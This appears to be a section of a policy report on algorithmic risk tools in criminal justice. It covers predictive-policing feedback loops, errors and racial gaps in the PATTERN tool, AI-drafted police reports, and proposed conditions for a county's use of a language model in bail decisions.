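Lum and Isaac showed how police predictions might shape later crime records in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published method on the city's records of drug crime and compared the results with their own estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The software would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the researchers assumed that patrols would discover extra crime in the targeted places, the software recommended those places even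 more.

Critics pointed out that people don't always use or sell drugs at home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use. This is a good defence of the logic, but a bigger limitation is that the Los Angeles trial and the Plainfield contract covered mostly burglary, vehicle crime, robbery and assault, which victims often report themselves.

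*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics with a simple model of two areas. Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 10 recorded incidents and B with 5. One officer visits one area each day and discovers an incident on 60 percent of visits, in either area. For now, residents report nothing.

If the officer divides the visits in proportion to the records, A gets about 10 of the first 15 visits and B gets 5. The officer discovers about 6 incidents in A and 3 in B, which brings the records to 16 and 8. A still appears to have twice as much crime as B, and on average that ratio will stay the same.

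Chance can move the result in either direction, because an early discovery attracts later patrols. Ensign and colleagues treat the records as coloured balls in an urn. The colour drawn each day decides which area police patrol, and each discovery adds another ball of that colour. In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 5. The average is 67 percent, and 95 percent of runs settle between about 42 and 87 percent. In about 9 percent of runs, B ends up with the larger share. Collecting more data does not correct the split, even though the areas are the same.

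The error grows if the officer always goes to the area with more records. After 100 days, A will have about 70 recorded incidents, and B will still have 5.

Proportional patrols also fail when the areas really differ. If A receives a share x of the visits, and a visit discovers an incident with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, then

A's share of new incidents = xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B].

Suppose police split their visits equally between areas A and B, and an officer discovers an incident on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. B then accounts for 52.4 percent of new incidents, so it gets slightly more visits, which raises its share again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives every patrol, although it has only 10 percent more crime than A.

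The process can be very slow. If both areas start with 10 incidents, the average path reaches a 60 to 40 split only after about 1,400 incidents. The split develops faster when the software discards old records, as PredPol does by using only records from a limited period. In simulations of two areas, with figures from Oakland and a 1 percent chance of discarding each incident per round, the area with 57 percent of the crime ended up with all the patrols.

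### Victim reports and a correction

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. In the first example, if victims in A and B reported equally often, the split would gradually move to the correct 50–50. In the Oakland example, giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight lowers the busier area's long-run share from 100 percent to about 60, close to the correct 57. Because of residents' reports, a runaway loop is much less likely for burglary than for drug possession.

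Victim reports are also incomplete. If people in B reported crimes half as often as people in A, the records would settle at two crimes in A for every one in B, even though crime was equal. Most violent crimes in the United States go unreported, and according to figures cited by The Markup, Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and higher-income victims.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of each area's discovered incidents equal to its share of patrols. In the example, A receives two-thirds of the visits and B receives one-third, so the software would discard 4 of the 6 incidents discovered in A and 1 of the 3 discovered in B, keeping 2 from each. The records would then move towards equality, and in simulations the corrected software settled around the true rates.

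The correction works only if officers search equally hard in both areas and the department knows which incidents officers discovered. Plainfield's crime reports did not show whether a resident or an officer had reported the incident. A department also needs to log where officers went. The Markup asked 38 departments for this information, and only Plainfield supplied enough of it for an analysis.

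### What happened on real streets

For a feedback loop to form, predictions must change where police patrol, patrols must change what police record, and the new records must change later predictions. The third step was built into PredPol's software, which recalculated its forecasts every day. Evidence on the other two is mixed.

Crime forecasts can start a feedback loop only if police follow them. In the Los Angeles trial, all the officers in a division together spent about ten hours a day in the boxes the software predicted. In Plainfield, police visited 129 of 23,760 predicted places, and officials said even those visits were coincidental.

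Patrols may also reduce recorded crime by deterring it. In the Southwest division, the share of crimes inside the software's boxes was 4.7 percent when officers did not have the map and 3.9 percent when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. If patrols do deter crime, a well-patrolled box will have less recorded crime, and the software may direct officers elsewhere. This is the reverse of a runaway loop, but it also makes the records understate the area's underlying risk.

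Two of the trial's researchers, both founders of PredPol, later worked with a colleague to compare arrests under the two kinds of map. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made more arrests inside the software's boxes, but no more than the higher crime there would explain.

This result is reassuring about switching from an analyst to the software. It does not show that either map was fair, because both relied on police records and officers went to the marked boxes whether the analyst or the software had chosen them. The trial also lasted only five to eight months in each division, which may be too short for a feedback loop to develop.

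The Markup (2021) examined real PredPol forecasts instead of simulated ones and found that they disproportionately targeted neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In 11 places that also supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. The pattern of forecasts is troubling, but the arrest rates do not suggest that the forecasts were producing arrests.

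Shreveport is a rare case that shows how a feedback loop could begin. After a few months, staff added the locations of police street interviews to the prediction maps, and commanders used the maps to choose the next targets. An interview prompted by the map could therefore lead commanders to target the same block again. However, commanders also tried to avoid blocks that officers had just patrolled, which would have worked against a loop.

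The racial effect depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using records from 2019 and 2020. Patrols shifted mostly towards white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. Both PredPol's method and ordinary hot-spot maps produced feedback loops. Bias grew faster with PredPol's method, but it was still fairer and more accurate on average.

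These studies show that a runaway feedback loop can occur under stated assumptions, but none of them traced one in a working police department from forecast to patrol to crime record and back to forecast.

### Loops in a county's bail records

Patrol records reach the county's tools through defendants' criminal histories. If officers on a heavily patrolled street arrest someone for drug possession and the case is still open when he is next arrested, the PSA adds points for the open case. The county's language model would read about the same case in his file. Neither tool corrects for the number of officers on the street.

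A bail risk rating can also affect the arrest data used to test it. Suppose a county releases 100 defendants rated high-risk and 100 rated medium-risk, and 30 in each group commit one offence. Police would normally detect half of those offences and arrest 15 people from each group. If officers can see the ratings and watch the high-risk group closely enough to detect 80 percent of its offences, they will arrest 24 people from that group and still only 15 from the other. The ratings will then seem to identify the more dangerous defendants, although both groups offended at the same rate.

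Chicago's experience makes this a realistic concern, but no one has tested it for bail estimates from a language model. The simplest protection is to keep the estimates away from police. The county should also record how closely it supervised each released defendant, so it can compare rearrest rates among people under similar supervision.

Detention can create another loop. A defendant jailed partly because of a high risk score may plead guilty to get out sooner, and the conviction will then raise his score after any later arrest.

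### When language models write the records

Patrol software changes how many incidents police record, and a language model that drafts reports can also change the account of what happened. The best-known product of this kind is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024 and which uses a version of GPT-4. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it.

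There is little evidence on AI-drafted police reports. Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and reported in 2024 that the software did not help officers write reports faster. They measured time, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police the same year that they would not accept AI-drafted narratives. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the camera had picked up a children's film playing in the background.

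Anyone would notice the frog, but an extra officer is much easier to miss. These cases show that serious errors occur and that officers sometimes sign reports containing them, but not how common such errors are or whether officers make fewer mistakes when they write without help.

Calder and colleagues describe an evaluation that compared witness statements produced by the Hertfordshire tool with statements written by people. The two sets came from different source material, so a difference in quality could reflect the cases instead of the tool. A fairer test would give the same recordings to officers working with and without the software, then have reviewers check both sets of reports against the recordings.

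An error could pass from one AI model to another in the police uses that Calder and colleagues list as likely. One model might draft witness statements, and another might search them for passages that support one another. If the first model used the same phrase for two witnesses, the second could treat that phrase as evidence that they agreed. This is an inference from how the tasks fit together, because the researchers identified risks but did not measure them.

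Repeating an error could also distort the county's estimate. Suppose a draft wrongly states that a defendant resisted arrest, and a file summary repeats it. Without the statement, the county's model gives the defendant a 20 percent chance of rearrest (odds of 0.25). If one mention doubles the odds, the estimate rises to 33 percent. If the model counts the summary as independent evidence and doubles the odds again, the estimate reaches 50 percent.

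The figures are invented, and nobody has tested this exact sequence. But the tests with COMPAS cases suggest that changing the wording or the stated source can alter a model's answer, so a false detail may alter it too.

A loop of this kind could start faster than one in patrol data. PredPol had to recalculate its forecasts after new incidents arrived, whereas a language model can use a false sentence as soon as it appears in the file. If the judge then copies the model's wording into a bail order, that wording will appear in the next file as the court's own. Training a later model on those files could spread the error to other defendants, though that step is hypothetical.

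Language models could make it easier to correct the feedback loop between patrols and crime records. They could read old incident reports and label whether each one began with a victim's call or an officer's discovery, which Plainfield's records don't show. Staff would have to check a sample by hand and would still need patrol logs. Using language models in live dispatch could make the loop worse, since the demographic details that changed their urgency ratings could also change where officers went and what they discovered.

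### Keeping the first draft

In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One was designed not to keep its original drafts of police reports. Without those drafts, nobody can study how errors enter the reports. A defence lawyer could see the signed report but could not tell which sentences the officer had written, changed or left unchanged.

Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final version. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the department must keep a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. Utah's narrower law, passed in 2025, requires a notice on the report and a statement that the officer has checked its accuracy. Keeping every version makes disclosure more work, as it did in Hertfordshire.

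That extra work is worthwhile if the report may help keep someone in jail. With the draft, the recording and the final report, reviewers can count the software's errors and the share that officers corrected. If they find no invented facts in 300 randomly chosen reports, probably fewer than 1 percent of all the reports contain any. Without the drafts, reviewers could still find errors in the final reports, but could not tell whether the software or the officer had introduced them.

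The county should ask police to mark AI-drafted reports before they enter a pretrial file. It should give its own model the original documents instead of summaries, and withhold the model's earlier estimates and the reasons stated for them. For a sample of cases, an officer who has not seen the AI draft could write a second report from the same recording. The county could then run its model several times on each version of the file. If the estimates differ more between versions than between repeated runs on the same version, who or what wrote the report is affecting the advice the judge receives.

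## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

A tool that passes every test before use can still go wrong later. The US government has published a detailed record of how this happened with PATTERN, a points-based tool that the Federal Bureau of Prisons has used since January 2020. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review the tool and publish the results every year.

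PATTERN has separate points tables for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. It places each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments earn 15. Over 360 days of programmes, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120.

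### What reviewers found in PATTERN

In 2020, the Justice Department's research agency hired outside consultants to check the developers' work. The consultants found mistakes in the data behind the points, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The developers had counted participation in courses when they meant to count completion, and had counted each day of work in the prison industries programme as a separate completed work programme.

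Correcting the data changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible answers. About 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women in custody moved to a different risk level, and just over 4 percent crossed the threshold for the extra credit. The AUC was similar for both versions, ranging from 0.77 to 0.79 for the flawed one and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected one, so someone had to read the code to find the errors.

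The scoring instructions contained typing errors too. One doubled the points added to men's violent risk scores for a recent serious offence in prison. The Bureau reassessed 1,745 people after such errors affected their risk levels.

Staff also made mistakes when they scored prisoners by hand. For more than 20 percent of people in custody, staff recorded a different risk level from the one a computer program calculated. Staff had saved only the final level in the computer system, not the answers used to calculate it, so researchers had to look for the causes in a sample of paper files. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

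The agency reported the data errors in January 2021, but the corrected version did not take effect until April 2022. Officials wanted outside experts to check the new weights first, which was a reasonable precaution, but the Bureau kept scoring people for those 15 months with weights it knew came from faulty data.

### A racial gap that grew under annual review

The reviewers also checked whether people of different races with the same score reoffended equally often. The table shows how much less likely Black men were to reoffend, in percentage points, than white men with the same general score. It combines results from the 2021 review and the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

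| Year of release | Overprediction for Black men |
|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | None detected |
| 2016 | 2 points |
| 2017 | 3 points |
| 2019 | 6.6 points |

The researchers scored all these people with the same version of PATTERN, so the gap grew without any change to the tool.

Among men released in 2019, PATTERN's false positive rate was 41 percent for Black men and 19 percent for white men. Different base rates would produce some gap even with a well-calibrated tool, which was the best defence of COMPAS. That defence only partly applies to PATTERN, because its medium and high risk ratings were less reliable for Black men. Of the men given those ratings, 66 percent of Black men and 72 percent of white men reoffended.

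The violence table underestimated Black men's risk by about 5 points, and the general table underestimated Native American men's risk by more than 12, so no single adjustment would fix these errors. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial effect. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest, but the National Institute of Justice could not say when it would be ready.

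The First Step Act requires the annual review but does not specify how large a gap would require the Bureau to stop using the tool. The reviews are also slow. The last people in the 2019 group left prison that September, the researchers followed them for three years, and the results came out in August 2024. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office to oversee time credits and compliance with the Act. That at least makes somebody responsible, though the announcement did not mention PATTERN.

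### Michigan's 30 percent

Michigan's new prison classification system started on 1 December 2026, as Daily Press reported. In its announcement, carried in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the state promised that the system would improve the prediction of future violence "by approximately 30%", a figure that could mean very different things.

A 30 percent improvement in prediction can mean several things. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will commit violence, and staff can place 100 people in high security. If the old system picked out 20 of the 50 and the new one picks out 26, that is a 30 percent improvement. The figure could also mean that the AUC rose by 30 percent, from 0.65 to about 0.85, which would beat almost every tool in the research. Or it could mean that the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.695, a modest gain that puts it 30 percent further above the 0.5 expected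 from guessing.

The department has not published enough to show which of these readings is correct. Cartwright also noted that the department had not explained which facts the system uses, whether staff can override it or how anyone will check it for bias. Other states have been more open. In 2024, Severson, Guerin and colleagues published *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*, a full validation of the state's prison classification.

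Michigan rightly plans to judge the pilot's results before wider use. CBS News (2026) reported 355 assaults on staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, up from 299 and 481. A fall in these numbers would not prove that the tool works, because assaults could fall for other reasons. Since January 2026 the department has also announced 870 more high-security beds, and its safety plan covers contraband, programmes and staffing.

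The pilot also needs to run long enough to detect a change in violence. If the chosen prisons held 4,000 of the state's 32,000 prisoners and had an average share of the violence, they would see about 110 assaults a year. A 30 percent fall would bring that to 77. The difference of 33 is only slightly more than the 27 or so that chance could produce between two years. Three months would be too short to detect a fall of that size.

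Prisoners need a way to challenge how they are classified. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform described a young man who had been denied parole because the prison listed him as a gang member. A new review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years, and he was later released. A system that uses "real-time data" could catch such outdated entries sooner, but only if somebody keeps the data up to date.

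### Conditions for approval

The older tools supply a reason for each condition the county should set.

| Condition | What happened without it | What the county should require |
|---|---|---|
| Named purpose | Broward County used a scale designed for probation and parole before trial | One defined outcome, for bail hearings only |
| Local validation | OxRec predicted far too many offences in the Netherlands | A test on local files, against the PSA and judges' own estimates |
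| Published results | Nobody outside Michigan's department can interpret its 30 percent | The method, the calibration table and error rates by race |
| Logs | Federal prison staff saved risk levels without the answers behind them | The file, prompt, model version, every run and the judge's decision |
| Appeal | In Louisiana, a risk score alone can bar a prisoner from parole | A new run on a corrected file before the hearing, and a judge free to disregard it |
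| Suspension limits | PATTERN's racial gap kept growing | Limits set in advance, and an official who must act on them |

The official who can suspend the model should not work for the office that bought it. To make suspension practical, the county should keep the PSA running and avoid a contract that charges it for stopping. Lack of use should also be grounds for withdrawal, since some police departments kept paying for patrol forecasts that officers ignored.

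Switching a tool off does not help people it has already harmed. The Bureau could reassess 1,745 prisoners because it knew who they were. The county would need a similar list of everyone still in jail after a hearing that used the faulty version, and should offer each of them a new hearing within days.

### When the supplier changes the model

The PSA's points stay the same until its publisher changes them, and anyone can see the change. A company can replace the language model in a product without changing the product's name, and the county's validation then applies to a system it no longer uses. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to be built on commercial general-purpose models, which would leave most of them open to this kind of change.

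An AI model's answers can change abruptly between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou first reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy in identifying prime numbers had fallen from 98 percent in March 2023 to 2 percent in June. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The model had mostly switched from answering "yes" to answering "no", and had probably never been checking the numbers properly. That is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics, but a similar switch in a risk tool would still matter to a court, because the tool could flag nearly everyone, or nobody, from one day to the next.

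The county's contract should therefore name an exact model version and require notice before the supplier retires it. The prompt needs the same control, because in the study of homeless clients, one addition to the prompt greatly widened the largest gap between groups without changing accuracy. A change to the temperature setting, or to the software that turns scanned pages into text, also creates a new version of the system.

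### Chatbots that nobody approved

A county can reject the proposal and still have language models influencing bail decisions. A pretrial officer with 40 files to read could paste one into a public chatbot and ask for a summary. The county would have no log, the defence would not know, and confidential records would have gone to an outside company.

Something similar has already happened in federal courts. In October 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT on a draft opinion without permission and against his chambers' policy. The court issued the opinion with errors and later withdrew it. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi reported that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, on an order that also contained errors. Lawyers spotted these errors because they could check the text against the record.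 A slanted summary that an officer read and then deleted would be much harder to discover.

California's Rule of Court 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public systems and require them to take reasonable steps to check what the AI produces. A written rule will not stop everyone, so the county should also block public chatbots on the computers that hold case files, offer an approved tool for routine summaries, and regularly ask staff which AI tools they use, without threat of punishment.

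### The same error in many courts

A mistake in a widely used tool affects everyone it scores. Coding errors in PATTERN affected the whole federal prison system. In Britain, faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions of people who ran local branches. Each court saw one defendant whose branch appeared to be missing money, and it was years before the common cause was accepted.

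With language models, the common cause may be harder to see, because products with different names can use the same model. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even across companies.

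Those were mostly exam-style questions, and nobody has measured the overlap for rearrest predictions. But the finding should make the county wary of using a second model to confirm the first. Suppose each model is wrong for 20 percent of defendants. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong for 4 percent of defendants. If the second model were wrong in 60 percent of the cases the first got wrong, both would be wrong for 12 percent, and the judge would see the two models agree in each of those cases.

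Counties could reduce the risk that a faulty model goes unnoticed by reporting errors to a shared register that lists the underlying model as well as the product. A county might dismiss one arrest the system made up as a fluke, but 20 similar reports about the same model would suggest that the model is at fault.

### A retesting schedule

The schedule below might work for the county's model. Its limits are suggestions, and the county should set its own before it sees any results.

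| When | What staff check | What suspends the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 200 stored files, five runs each, against the approved version's answers | The average estimate moves by more than 2 points |
| Before any change to the model, prompt, settings or file format | All 1,000 stored files, including error rates by race and swaps of names and wording | The supplier makes the change before the county has approved it |
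| Every three months | Logs, appeals and the facts cited in 100 written assessments | Three or more assessments contain an invented fact |
| Every year | Outcomes in new cases, overrides and a comparison with the PSA | Any group's rearrest rate is more than 10 points from the stated one |
| After three years | Everything, with new test files | The county does not renew its approval |

The weekly check can detect small changes because it uses the same files each time. If repeated runs on a single file have a standard deviation of 6 points, chance would rarely move the average across files by more than about half a point. The check needs no new outcomes, so it can reveal an unannounced update within days.

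Checks against real outcomes are much less precise. With 200 people in the top group, a true rearrest rate of 40 percent and a 5-point limit, the county would suspend a perfectly calibrated model in about one year in seven. With a 10-point limit, it would do so in about four years in 1,000 and would still catch a 15-point error more than nine times in ten. These figures assume that judges keep releasing people in that group. If the model's advice leads judges to detain nearly everyone in the group, too few outcomes will remain to check the advice, and the county should stop showing it.

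A single county could miss a racial gap like PATTERN's. With 500 defendants in each of two groups and a base rate of 20 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a real gap of 3 points would usually look like chance. Counties that use the same model and prompt should pool their results.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

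The word "solely" matters because a supplier of the county's model could argue that the model also relies on convictions and missed hearings, which are verifiable facts. If regulators agreed, the model would probably count as high-risk instead, because that category includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement and tools that help courts interpret facts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document them, build in logging and allow for human oversight. Users must keep the logs for at least six months and suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers people's rights. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and at least some model updates would count as substantial.

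The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these. A buyer should therefore check the amended text before relying on a supplier's account of its duties.

The United States has no equivalent law, and the county's duties would depend on its state. Section 1320.35 of California's Penal Code requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years, including for bias by race and sex, and to publish the studies and the weight of each item. Idaho bars the makers of pretrial tools from using trade secrecy to withhold information from defendants. Wisconsin's *Loomis* ruling requires warnings with COMPAS scores.

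Lawmakers wrote these rules with fixed tools in mind. A county could validate a language model every three years, as California requires, while its supplier replaced the model several times in between. The county also could not publish the weight of each item, because a language model has no list of weighted items. Nguyen and colleagues found that some states, including Pennsylvania, have regulations listing the facts a tool may consider, such as age and prior convictions. A model that reads whole files would break such a rule unless staff first removed all other information.

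They also found little sign that these policies require tools to treat similar people alike. This matters more with a language model, which can give different estimates for two defendants with the same facts.

### Prohibition or regulated use

Two organisations published advice on AI in criminal justice in autumn 2026. One was the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform agency, whose final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), covers policing, evidence and courts. The commission's *Project Overview* describes the report as the first comprehensive study of the subject in Canada, with 29 recommendations.

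In March, the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published a framework for the agencies that buy the tools. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) includes a protocol for prohibited systems, a procurement guide and separate advice on general-purpose AI. In September, the Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied the framework to police report writing, public defenders' use of general-purpose tools and prison classification. The Council neither endorses nor rejects any product, because it holds that the same technology raises different questions depending on its users, its purpose and the people it affects. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), written for the same project, similarly complains that people often govern very different tools as if they were one category.

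An agency can follow the Council's steps and still persuade itself to adopt a product it already wants. Legislation that a law commission might propose would bind even a reluctant agency, but it takes years to pass and may be out of date by then.

Some people would go further and ban the use of AI to predict whether a person will offend. They can point out that PATTERN's racial gap grew while experts were measuring it every year, so careful monitoring does not guarantee a remedy. A correction the following year does little for a defendant who loses a job after a month in jail. A ban would also give up less than it might seem to, because the older tools have improved real decisions only slightly, and nobody has shown that a language model improves bail decisions.

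One argument for regulated use is that judges already predict reoffending, often badly and without leaving a record that anyone can test. A ban would leave those errors in place and might push language models into less visible roles, such as writing summaries that nobody validates because they contain no score. A ban on all testing would also prevent anyone from finding out whether the models help.

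The second set of arguments is a good reason to allow tests on old files and a randomised trial with safeguards, but not to show an untested percentage to a judge who is deciding whether to jail someone. The county should keep the model out of ordinary bail hearings until a trial shows that it leads to better decisions than judges already make with the PSA. If no group of counties will pay for a trial large enough to show that, a ban on using these estimates to detain people would be the better policy.
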